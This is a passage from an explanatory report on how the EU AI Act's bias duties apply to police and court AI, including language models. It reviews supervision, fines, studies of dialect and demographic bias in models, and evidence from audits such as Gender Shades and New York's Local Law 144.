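Only a targeted search for a known suspect needs authorisation. If the court or authority refuses, Article 26(10) requires the police to stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. Every search must be linked to a crime, a criminal case, a missing person or the threat of a crime. Member states may adopt stricter rules.

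The judge examines whether the search is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, but does not have to ask whether the software makes more false matches in the suspect's ethnic group. Bias is more likely to show in the records. The police must document every use in the case file, which the authorities can request, and report each year on their use of these systems. The annual reports may combine several deployments, and Article 26(10) does not require them to count false matches, either in total or by group.

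To guard against wrong matches, Article 14(5) requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this requirement disproportionate, so the protection may be weakest where a false match can lead to an arrest.

### Using a system before anyone has assessed it

Article 46 allows a market surveillance authority to authorise a system temporarily before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting lives. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements.

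In an urgent case, the police can start without this authorisation if there are exceptional reasons of public security or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. After a bombing, for example, a force might use a new face search program that night and request authorisation the next day. If the authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and discard all the results.

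The exception is reasonable for a real emergency, but discarding a false match does not undo an arrest based on it. The authority may also struggle to judge bias quickly if the company has not finished its tests. The Act requires the request "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours, whereas police who search for a suspect's face have 48 hours to make theirs.

### The supervisors

Under Article 74(8), the market surveillance authority for police and court AI must be a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. It may not take instructions from the government or interfere with judges' decisions. It could therefore examine the company that made a court's software, but not tell a judge how much weight to give the output.

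These authorities can enter business premises, make unannounced inspections and demand full access to the technical file and the training and test data. They can obtain the source code if other tests have proved insufficient. If a police force built the tool, the technical file stays on the force's premises, and only staff with security clearance may read it. Under Article 82, an authority can also order action against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. This power matters for bias because the Act sets no limit on differences in error rates between groups.

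Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents under Article 77. Since the Omnibus, they request them from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the provider or the police if necessary. This spares an equality body a dispute with the company but makes it dependent on another regulator, though it can still ask the company directly if other laws give it that power. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has broken the law, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test of the AI system.

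Some member states have not yet named that other regulator, although the deadline passed in August 2025. The Future of Life Institute found on 17 June 2026 that nine of the 27 had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, the body that approves outside assessors. Twelve had made only partial appointments or proposals, and six had named neither authority. All 27 had listed their fundamental rights bodies.

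No later count of states seems to be available, and some have probably caught up. In *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, Cabas Arráiz (2026) identified 41 market surveillance authorities in September, but one country can have many, and the total covers three countries outside the EU. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reports that the member states complied and notified about 2,000 bodies. This figure is hard to reconcile with the two law-tracking counts. They may differ because governments notified existing regulators before national law gave those regulators powers over AI.

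A state that counts as having named its authorities may still lack a proper supervisor for police AI. Hungary named a government minister as its market surveillance authority, and a minister is unlikely to meet the independence test in Article 74(8). Denmark named its data protection authority and its Court Administration. The European Commission warns in *market surveillance authorities under ai act* that it may use an infringement procedure to take a state that missed the deadline to court.

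Staffing is another constraint. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a German draft law proposed the equivalent of 100 full-time staff for the national body, which would also have to advise companies and run a testing programme. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) summarises press reports from September that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement of the Act.

Some police tools may also have a different supervisor. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The exceptions include court systems and some systems that law enforcement authorities provide themselves. On this wording, if a company sold the police a profiling tool based on its own language model, the AI Office would supervise the company, while the national authority would supervise the police.

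### What an affected person can do

People have to know about a system before they can challenge it. Deployers must normally tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. For law enforcement, Article 26(11) refers instead to the Law Enforcement Directive, which lets states delay, restrict or omit this information to protect an investigation.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they believe it harms their health, safety or rights. If police kept a man in custody after a high score, he could ask what role the score played and what the main elements of the decision were. He might learn from the answer that the police had entered someone else's conviction, but he probably couldn't detect bias, because he would need error rates for many people to do that.

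EU or national law can restrict the right to an explanation under Article 86. The right covers decisions "taken by the deployer", which may leave a gap when a probation service uses the system to calculate a score and a judge relies on that score to make the decision. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but the high-risk classification it depends on starts only in December 2027.

Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not give the person a right to a decision on it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act also does not create its own right to sue. People can still sue under other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection. A data protection complaint may be the better route, because the person can go to court if the authority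 does not report on its progress within three months.

### Fines, and whether the police pay them

A company that breaches its main duties as a provider, including those on bias, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies and, since the Omnibus, to small mid-caps. A vendor with a turnover of €10 million could therefore pay at most €300,000.

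Each member state decides to what extent its authorities may fine public bodies, so one state could fine its police while another exempts them. An exemption could cover even a force that has built its own tool and has all the duties of a provider. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine EU bodies such as Europol.

Exempting the police from fines can be justified, since a fine mainly moves public money from one budget to another. An order to stop using a biased score would protect people more directly, and authorities can issue one even where they can't impose fines. But without fines, a police force that skips its checks risks little if nobody inspects it. Article 27 is also missing from the list of duties that carry the €15 million maximum fine, so the penalty for omitting an impact assessment depends on national law.

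### Do secrecy and self-assessment empty the bias duties?

Police may start using a reoffending score that only its developer has assessed, with results that outsiders cannot check. Either independent testing or outside scrutiny would make the lack of the other less worrying. Without them, the company could choose a flattering measure of bias, and defence lawyers and journalists might not even learn that the score exists. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that limited public information and the lack of a right to sue leave enforcement almost entirely to the authorities.

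Defenders of secrecy argue that publicity would help criminals and that regulators keep full access. This is convincing for some details, such as the phrases that make a program flag someone as an extremist, because people could avoid them if the police published them. It is much less convincing for error rates, because a burglar gains nothing from learning that a face search makes more false matches among women. NIST already publishes such results.

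Full access also helps only if a regulator uses it. A law professor could warn about OxRec's neighbourhood factor because outsiders knew of it, but the scale of the software errors became clear only when the inspectorate examined the program. Weak compliance with New York's law on audits of hiring software suggests that publicity has its own limits.

The bias duties can therefore be enforced, since an authority that requests the test file can discover that a company never compared ethnic groups, and order the product off the market. But a small authority must choose which files to request, and the closed register contains almost no information to guide that choice. Adding error rates by group to the closed entries would help it choose without making anything public. Publishing each tool's name, purpose and error rates, but not its detection rules, would let outsiders help too, and would rarely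 harm an investigation.

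## Do the rules reach general-purpose language models?

The high-risk rules apply to a language model once someone offers or adopts it for a use listed in Annex III. The duties on bias then usually fall on the company that turned the model into a police or court tool, not on the developer that trained it. That company can test the tool's output but will rarely see the training data. Tests from 2025 and 2026 still find that language models treat people differently because of dialect, religion or sex, and that telling a model to obey discrimination law does not reliably prevent this.

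### When a chatbot becomes a high-risk system

A *general-purpose AI model*, such as the language model behind ChatGPT or Claude, can perform many different tasks. Watford (2026) reports in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* that American police departments increasingly use AI to draft reports and to search body-camera footage, jail calls and case files. The developer of a general-purpose model did not design it for these jobs and may not know that a police force relies on it.

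The Act distinguishes a model from a *system*, the finished product that people use. The high-risk rules cover systems, so the same model can be used in one product that is high-risk and another that isn't. The table applies Annex III's entries to some typical tasks.

| Task | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Turn an officer's dictated notes into a report | Not high-risk if the software assesses nobody |
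| Summarise a file before an officer assesses a suspect | May qualify for the filter as preparatory work |
| Judge whether a witness is credible | High-risk, point 6(c) |
| Suggest how precedents apply to a case, or draft the judgment | High-risk, point 8(a) |
| Rank emergency calls by urgency | High-risk, point 5(d), on emergency services |

Summaries are the hardest to classify because a language model that reduces 200 pages to one has to select which details to include. If it describes the suspect as unreliable or dangerous, it is probably profiling them, in which case its provider cannot use the filter that exempts some systems from the high-risk rules.

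An ordinary chatbot can also be high-risk, even if its provider makes no version for police. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. This applies especially where such uses are feasible and the provider could reasonably foresee them. On this reading, the makers of the leading chatbots must either clearly exclude police and court uses or meet the high-risk requirements themselves.

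### Who becomes the provider

A company that builds a witness-assessment program on another firm's model and sells it under its own name is the program's provider under the Act's ordinary definition. Under Article 25, someone who takes over a finished system becomes its provider if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

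If a court subscribes to a general chatbot whose developer has clearly excluded judicial use, and tells its clerks to draft judgments with it, the court has changed the system's purpose and becomes its provider. It must then manage the system's risks, test it for bias and write the technical file without having seen how it works, which few courts could do.

How the rules apply is less clear if a judge pastes a case file into a chatbot without the court's knowledge. The judge is using the chatbot outside the developer's intended purpose, but the court has not decided to put a new system into service. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle such cases.

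### What usage policies change

Developers can try to keep their models out of criminal justice through usage policies that customers accept. When Anthropic published an experiment on discrimination in 2023, it said it did not "endorse or permit" automated decisions by language models in the high-risk cases it had studied.

Such a ban helps a developer argue that its chatbot is not high-risk, as long as its advertising does not promote the forbidden use.

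A clear ban also releases the developer from a duty to help a customer who ignores it. Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider of a system to give the new provider the necessary information, technical access and help, but not if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The court in the example would therefore have all the duties of a provider but no right to the developer's documentation.

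The ban offers the defendant little protection. The developer can close the court's account, but it may never learn of the use, and the defendant is not a party to the contract. A ban on automated decisions also covers less than the Act does. A judge who asks a chatbot which precedents fit the facts, and then decides alone, might comply with such a ban while still using the chatbot for a high-risk purpose.

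### The separate duties on models

Developers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since August 2025, whether or not anyone uses their models for high-risk purposes. Article 53 requires them to keep two sets of documentation. The fuller set, listed in Annex XI, is available on request to the AI Office and national authorities, and includes any methods the developer used to detect identifiable biases in the training data. The shorter set, listed in Annex XII, is for companies that build systems on the model. It covers the type and origin of the data and how the developer selected and cleaned them, but does not mention bias.

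A regulator may therefore learn how the developer looked for bias, but the company responsible for a biased police tool does not. Annex XI also does not require the developer to look for bias. It requires a description of methods only "where applicable", so a developer that used none has little to describe.

The Commission's *Code of Practice* for these models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, but signatories must also consider other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A biased tool in one country's police force would probably be too small to count as a large-scale risk.

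Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does too little about the fairness of agents' decisions. They also argue that agents widen the information gaps between the developer of the model, the provider of the system and the deployer.

### Dialect and hypothetical verdicts

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of language models in a criminal setting, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers gave models short texts in either African American English or Standard American English, without mentioning race. One set paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with their Standard American English translations, such as "I be so happy" with "I am so happy". A second set used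 unrelated tweets in each dialect.

The researchers then described a trial in which the text was the only evidence, and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to conviction or acquittal. In a second experiment, they told the model that the defendant had committed first-degree murder and compared the probabilities it gave to a life sentence and the death penalty.

| Outcome the model preferred | African American English | Standard American English |
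|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence | 27.7% | 22.8% |

Tests with other texts, including Appalachian English and text garbled on purpose, suggested that a general bias against non-standard English could not explain the negative stereotypes behind these results. The models also described African Americans in positive terms when asked about them directly. Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, had improved these descriptions but had no clear effect on the prejudice against the dialect. A provider that tests a court tool only by naming defendants' ethnic groups could therefore miss a bias that appears when the tool processes the defendants' own words.

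The percentages are a poor guide to real trials, because no court convicts someone on the basis of a tweet, and strong evidence in a real case file might outweigh the effect of dialect. The 12 model versions, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, are also long out of date.

Newer models still show the prejudice in other tasks. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) covers 19 models from nine organisations. All of them rated writers of African American English as less professional and less educated. They also rated the texts as angrier, although the difference was statistically significant for only nine models. Police software that scans messages for threats could therefore mistake the dialect for aggression.

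The prejudice extends to other varieties of English. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), ten models linked both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative descriptions in a housing context. The models did not consistently do the same with Nigerian Standard English, which has high status in Nigeria, so a dialect's prestige seems to matter as well as its speakers' race.

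The closest evidence for Europe is *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), which reports mostly moderate to large effects against people who write in dialect. Rewording the prompt for one model did not change the direction of the bias. None of these later tests had models give verdicts, so it is uncertain how far dialect would influence a current model in a criminal case.

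### Emergency calls

A more recent paper, *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a task that Annex III lists. The models rated the urgency of invented emergency calls on a five-level scale. Each call had two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether the caller described the suspect as a Black man. The models gave 19,800 ratings in English and Mandarin Chinese.

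When the call described violence in progress, the detail made almost no difference. In ambiguous calls, it moved the rating by about a fifth of a level on average, in either direction. In English, nine of the 11 models rated a bag abandoned in the subway as more urgent if the man who left it appeared to be Muslim. But when a man who appeared to be Muslim loitered near a monument, a few models rated the call as much less urgent, and Claude's rating fell by 1.7 levels. Callers who said a Black man was following them home got a less urgent rating on average than callers who did not mention race.

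Lower urgency can also be discriminatory or dangerous, because the caller may wait longer for help. A provider that checked only whether its tool was too harsh on minorities would miss this. Providers would also need to test every language their tool operates in, since the average effect of gender was about twice as large in Chinese as in English. The choice of model mattered even more, with DeepSeek V3.2's ratings shifting eight times as much on average as Llama 4 Maverick's.

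### Telling a model that discrimination is illegal

Instructing a model to obey the law would be an easy way for developers to reduce bias, if it worked. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Anthropic tested this on its model Claude 2.0. The researchers generated 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the demographic details of the person concerned. Without special instructions, the model favoured some groups and disadvantaged others in certain settings. Carefully worded additions to the prompt, including warnings that discrimination is illegal, greatly reduced both effects.

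Later results are much less encouraging. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) describes tests of the openly available models Gemma and LLaMA on university admissions and hiring. Telling the models not to discriminate because it is "illegal and unethical" increased the measured bias by 70% in admissions and 141% in hiring. Some stronger instructions seemed to reduce bias, but only because the model then rejected nearly everyone. A parole tool that recommended release for nobody would likewise treat groups equally, but it would be useless.

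Anti-bias instructions that work in a simple test can also fail when realistic detail is added. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, two of which referred to the law. Models showed little bias when they screened plain job applications. After the researchers added a company's name and culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. The published averages combine all four instructions, so they do not show the separate effect of the two that referred to the law.

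*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) is the closest retest of Anthropic's scenarios. Christian and Mazor gave 65 scenarios to GPT-4.1 and a small Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared each answer with the one the model gave when the prompt omitted the person's race and gender. Telling the models not to discriminate reduced the average advantage of some groups but did not remove it. It also moved individual answers further from those given without race and gender. For GPT-4.1, the average distance rose from 3.85 to 4.85 on a logarithmic scale of the odds of a "yes". Asking GPT-4.1 to imagine that it did not know the person's race and gender raised the distance to 9.24.

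*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that neither of two anti-bias prompts consistently reduced gender bias in hiring. Providers should therefore test whether such a prompt works rather than treat it as evidence of compliance.

Hiding the information works better than asking a model to ignore it. Christian and Mazor let models send a redacted version of the case to a fresh copy of themselves, so the removed details could not influence the copy's answer. A supplier of police AI could similarly remove names and ethnic descriptions before the model reads a file. But a suspect's quoted words would still reveal their dialect, and Karvonen and Marks found that even membership of a college alumni group could reveal race. Some details, such as a witness's description of the attacker, may also be evidence the police need.

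### A rule in the prompt is not a law

These experiments do not measure how legislation affects developers. Anthropic's experiment added a legal warning to the prompt but did not change the model. The warning might have worked just as well if the law it mentioned did not exist. A new law would not change a finished model unless its developer retrained it or someone altered its instructions.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) finds that 29 models tended to favour female and Black job applicants and to penalise disabled applicants, and traces the pattern to how developers train the models. But developers may adjust their training because of public criticism, customers' wishes or their own values, as well as the law, and the study's results do not separate these motives. To find out whether legislation changes training, researchers would have to compare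 what developers did before and after a rule applied to them, and rule out other causes.

### Can a company comply without seeing the training data?

A company that buys access to a language model for its police tool must still show that the tool meets the Act's requirements. The most detailed study of this problem, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), concerns recruitment, which is also on the Annex III list. The researchers worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a system that uses another company's language model to read CVs and score applicants. They turned the high-risk requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions.

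Their checklist applies Article 10, on data and bias, only to the data used for testing, because the bank's system uses the bought model without further training. Article 10(6) limits the data duties in this way for systems developed without techniques that involve training a model.

The checklist's reading is more workable than the alternative, which is that Article 10 covers the model's training data even when somebody else trained the model, because the system still depends on it. Under that alternative, the company would be responsible for data it cannot inspect, and hardly any closed model could lawfully form part of a high-risk system. The legislators can't have intended this, because Article 25(4) expressly provides for companies that build high-risk systems from other firms' components. The awkward result of the checklist's reading is that neither the company nor the model's developer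 has a duty under Article 10 to examine the model's training data for bias. If the company trains the model further on its own police files, it must at least examine those files.

Even on the narrower reading, the company has plenty of bias testing it can do. Suppose the maker of the probation score now sells a program that uses a bought model to summarise files. The company could write 500 artificial files, each in two versions that differ only in the person's dialect or religion. It could then compare how often the summaries of each version omit a favourable fact, such as a completed drug treatment. This test needs no sensitive data about real people. But it would not show whether the program makes more mistakes about real members of a minority, whose files may differ in many ways, so the company would also need to test real files.

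However, testing from outside can reveal a bias without revealing its cause, and the company cannot correct data it does not have. Karvonen and Marks reduced bias to under 2.5 percentage points by altering the parts of a model's internal calculations that represent race and gender, but this requires access to the model's inner workings. A company can get that access by choosing a model that anyone may download. But it may then receive less documentation, because Article 53 exempts most freely licensed open-source models from the documentation duties.

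A bought model can also change after the tests. If the developer replaces it with a new version, the company's figures on bias no longer describe its product. Punzi and colleagues therefore ask providers how they control versions and detect faults that come from a supplier.

The provider therefore depends on its contract with the developer. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement that gives the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply, but a small police supplier has little power to negotiate with a large AI developer. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model contract terms but had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote. They conclude that the Code of Practice does not solve this problem either, because its documentation form largely repeats what the Act requires. A supplier should at least secure a fixed model version, notice of changes and the results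 of the developer's own bias tests. If the developer refuses, the supplier may have to choose another model, because the supplier remains responsible for the finished tool.

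## Do bias rules and audits change the systems developers build?

Companies have reduced bias after researchers exposed it, but nobody seems to have shown that a legal duty to test for bias has reduced it in a police or court system. After a 2018 audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, the three companies it named soon cut their highest error rates by about 18 to 30 percentage points. New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software has led to few published audits and no measured improvement. In Europe, the AI Act's duties do not yet apply, and researchers who interviewed developers found only patchy testing for bias.

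### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would be a measurably narrower gap between groups' error rates that researchers could trace to a rule. They would test a product before and after the rule took effect, and do the same for similar products the rule did not cover. Suppose a face search wrongly matches 0.10% of photo pairs in one group and 0.01% in another, and three years after a new law the rates are 0.04% and 0.01%. If products the law did not cover improved just as much, the law probably did not cause the improvement.

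Other signs of success can mislead. A company can complete its technical file without changing its product. Overall accuracy can improve while the gap in error rates between groups stays the same. A company can even close that gap by making more mistakes about the group it used to treat better.

There can be no evidence yet on whether the Act's high-risk duties change the systems developers build, because the duties start in December 2027. To measure the effect later, researchers will need data from well before that date, since companies that prepare early will already have changed their products. Because older systems get a grace period, researchers could compare police tools launched just before the deadline with tools launched just after it. But suppliers choose their launch dates, and those with the weakest products have the most reason to launch before the deadline. NIST's repeated tests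 could provide the data for face recognition, but there is no comparable public series for reoffending scores.

### How developers were preparing for the Act

The most detailed study of preparation is FRA's, published in December 2025. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, its researchers interviewed 38 people in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven were from providers, 10 from deployers and five from organisations that were both, and the other 12 were experts. The systems were for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

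None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way, according to FRA. They mostly examined data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, though some also looked for bias. More of them knew about the risk of discrimination than in FRA's similar 2020 study, but this did not necessarily lead to better assessments or remedies.

Six of the interviews, with one provider, two deployers and three experts, concerned law enforcement. The interviewees discussed two kinds of system. One estimates how likely a report to the police is to be false, mainly where someone may have invented a theft or burglary to claim insurance. The other estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, attacking other prisoners or harming themselves. The provider and one of the deployers knew of no particular risk to fundamental rights.

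An independent expert saw risks in the false-report system. Police officers write the reports it analyses, and their wording may carry bias. The system may also misjudge people who speak the language less well, such as tourists and immigrants. An expert who had helped develop the system thought the risks were very limited, because bias also exists when people look for false reports without software. That defence is weak unless someone compares bias with and without the software, and FRA describes no such comparison. One expert said the system's deployer had done no assessment because it believed the system did not process personal data, but another expert disagreed.

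The prison system's deployer said that two audits had found no bias related to the variables the system uses, but an expert told FRA that the system seemed to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk levels, and foreign prisoners lower levels than nationals. Both accounts could be true. An audit of the system's inputs could miss a difference between ethnic groups if ethnic origin was not an input, and a higher average score does not prove that the system makes more errors about a group. Error rates by group would help show whether the system is biased, but FRA's account does not include them.

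Companies and employers that use AI in recruitment had the most experience with bias. One provider used nationality as a rough substitute for ethnic origin, which CVs often omit. An expert tried to predict candidates' gender from the rest of their profile, and treated the data as free of gender bias if the prediction failed. One deployer measured bias by gender and age but took no new steps as a result. Another chose a metric it could explain to non-technical staff, and admitted that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories".

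A few answers suggest that the Act was already having an influence. One provider of asylum systems said its adoption had revived an internal discussion about fundamental rights. Several people expected the law to help them build better systems or to drive out careless competitors. One provider had not written internal guidelines because its customers showed too little interest in fundamental rights, which suggests that market demand alone may not be enough. But a provider of recruitment systems thought the Act could also push companies towards simpler software outside its definition of AI.

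Customers can also press for changes even when the law doesn't require it. A deployer in education feared that a reading test underrated children who spoke another language at home. It asked the provider to adjust the texts and to let schools register children as second-language learners. FRA does not report whether the scores became fairer.

The study is useful evidence about practice before the Act's duties applied, but weak evidence about the Act's effects. Its sample is not representative, and a single provider cannot represent Europe's police suppliers. FRA had trouble finding people willing to talk, so those who agreed may have been more confident about their systems than others. The lack of structured assessments does not mean that these organisations will break the law, since the duties did not yet apply and guidance was missing. In its press release on the study, FRA (2025) called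 the effectiveness of current measures against AI risks "unproven" and recommended that the EU and its member states pay for more testing.

### Guidance for police and developers

Europol tried to fill part of the gap in guidance with *AI bias in law enforcement*, published in June 2025. CDE Almería's *Understanding and mitigating bias to harness AI responsibly* (2025), a page from a university documentation centre, lists the guide's ten recommendations. These include that police forces should document each stage of a system's life, test for bias before and after they start using the system, and apply fairness tests to the final decisions of the people who rely on its output. Notes de seguretat's *How to avoid artificial intelligence bias in policing* (2025), a post on a Catalan government blog, adds that the guide recommends independent audits before and during use.

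The guide therefore recommends more than the Act requires. The Act lets most providers of police tools check their own systems and does not expressly require police to test final decisions for bias. Europol advises police forces to standardise their fairness metrics, but the right metric depends on what a system is for. A force would do better to standardise how it chooses a metric, which also fits Europol's advice to consider the context of each system.

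Europol has not always followed such advice. Computer Weekly reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor examined machine-learning models Europol had developed earlier and found that risks of bias "were not considered". Europol never used those models in operations because it lacked the legal mandate. The guide suggests greater awareness of bias since then, but police forces do not have to follow it, and there seems to be no public record of how many do or what their tests have found.

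National governments are also issuing guidance. Estonia's justice ministry published an *Algorithmic bias risk management guideline* (Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues, 2025) in October 2025. Spain has gone further by running a *regulatory sandbox*, in which companies develop or test AI under a regulator's supervision. It admitted 12 high-risk systems in 2025, and the authorities used the experience to write guides for companies. A sandbox could produce very good evidence of whether systems become fairer, because the regulator can see them before and after changes. But Spain does not seem to have published error rates by group, so its sandbox has not yet shown that the systems improved in this way.

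### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The strongest evidence of change comes from an audit that no law required. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that classify faces as male or female, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++). They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by sex and skin tone. All three products misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

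The researchers told the companies about the results, then published them with the companies' names. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit (2017 tests) | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
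| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All five companies had error rates below 1% for lighter-skinned men in 2018. The gaps at the three named companies therefore shrank because their software got better at classifying darker-skinned women, not worse at classifying lighter-skinned men.

The audit may not explain the whole improvement, but the evidence suggests that it contributed. *Actionable Auditing* reports that all three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months of it. The two other companies, Amazon and Kairos, still had very high error rates. If the technology had simply been improving everywhere, their systems should have improved too.

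But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs in 2017, so their results may have been even worse then and improved since. Two companies are a small comparison group, and they may have differed from the others in budget or skill. Some of the named companies may also have been working on new versions before they heard about the results.

The companies may also have improved mainly on the kind of photograph in the test, which used politicians' official portraits. These are well lit and face the camera, unlike most CCTV images. IBM tested its new version on its own similar set of photographs and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. Different photographs or settings may explain the difference, but a buyer who had seen only IBM's figure would have thought the problem nearly solved. Under the Act, most providers of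 police tools will produce such figures themselves.

The two audits are strong evidence that companies could reduce this bias quickly, and moderate evidence that publicity made them do so. They provide little direct evidence about the Act's bias duties, because they tested systems that guess a person's sex. That is a different task from finding a suspect in a database, and the Act's biometric entries do not cover it.

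### What the companies left unfixed

A third test suggests that companies concentrate on what auditors measure. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which earlier audits had not examined, for *Saving Face* (2020). They used photographs of 80 celebrities and compared accuracy across four groups defined by sex and skin tone. The table shows the gap between each company's best and worst group.

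| Company | Guessing sex | Guessing age within eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Amazon had only a small gap in guessing sex, the task for which the 2019 audit had named the company. Amazon had released a new version since that audit. This repeats the earlier pattern of a company improving after researchers named it, although the two tests used different photographs, so the exact improvement is unknown. With 400 photographs per group, Amazon's gap amounts to only two pictures and Microsoft's to one.

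Neither company had faced a public audit of its age estimates in this series, and both companies' estimates were least accurate for darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may encourage companies to correct only the tasks that auditors examine. The age results have no earlier baseline, so it is unclear whether the companies had neglected the problem or had tried and failed to fix it. But if Europe's bias standard prescribes one measure and a short list of groups, providers may well concentrate on those and leave other disparities uncorrected.

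Raji and colleagues also argue that auditors should examine how a company develops its product. They found that white people made up 74% of the celebrities Clarifai's program could recognise by name and 37% of those Microsoft's could, a difference in design that the accuracy figures did not reveal. They also point to studies of tax audits in Australia and Malaysia, where companies paid more of their taxes after auditors began to examine internal procedures as well as the final accounts. This evidence gives some support to the Act's rules on quality management and documentation. The comparison with tax audits is limited because tax law defines what a company owes, while the Act does not define how much bias is acceptable.

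Trying to reduce bias by representing marginalised groups better can also expose them to more surveillance and loss of privacy, as Raji and colleagues point out. For example, IBM built a face recognition data set called Diversity in Faces from photographs users had uploaded to Flickr. The licences allowed reuse, but neither the users nor the people in the pictures had agreed to appear in such a data set.

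### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion decisions to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools.

The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require the employer or the software company to correct a low one.

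*Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires these postings, covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer that posted neither has no such tool or is ignoring the law.

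Almost all the published ratios were above 0.8, the level below which US regulators suspect discrimination. The tools may have treated the groups roughly equally, but employers with bad results might also have stopped using the tool, decided that the law did not cover it, or not published. The law did some good if employers dropped biased tools, but applicants gained nothing if employers only withheld their results. Without results from before the law, the published ratios cannot show which of these happened.

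In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that enforcement of the law was weak. The city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, staff misdirected three-quarters of them.

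This is good evidence that an audit law can have little visible effect when employers decide whether it applies and the authority rarely checks. Nobody measured the tools themselves before and after the law, so the evidence does not show that audit duties cannot work. The Act's filter also relies on self-assessment, but it gives regulators more records to check than New York's law does.

Direct inspection by a regulator may have more effect. In 2024 the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, reported on its audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. It made almost 300 recommendations, some on testing for bias, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. This response was more specific than the one New York obtained, but the authority did not publish error rates showing that the tools improved.

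### Washington State's testing rule

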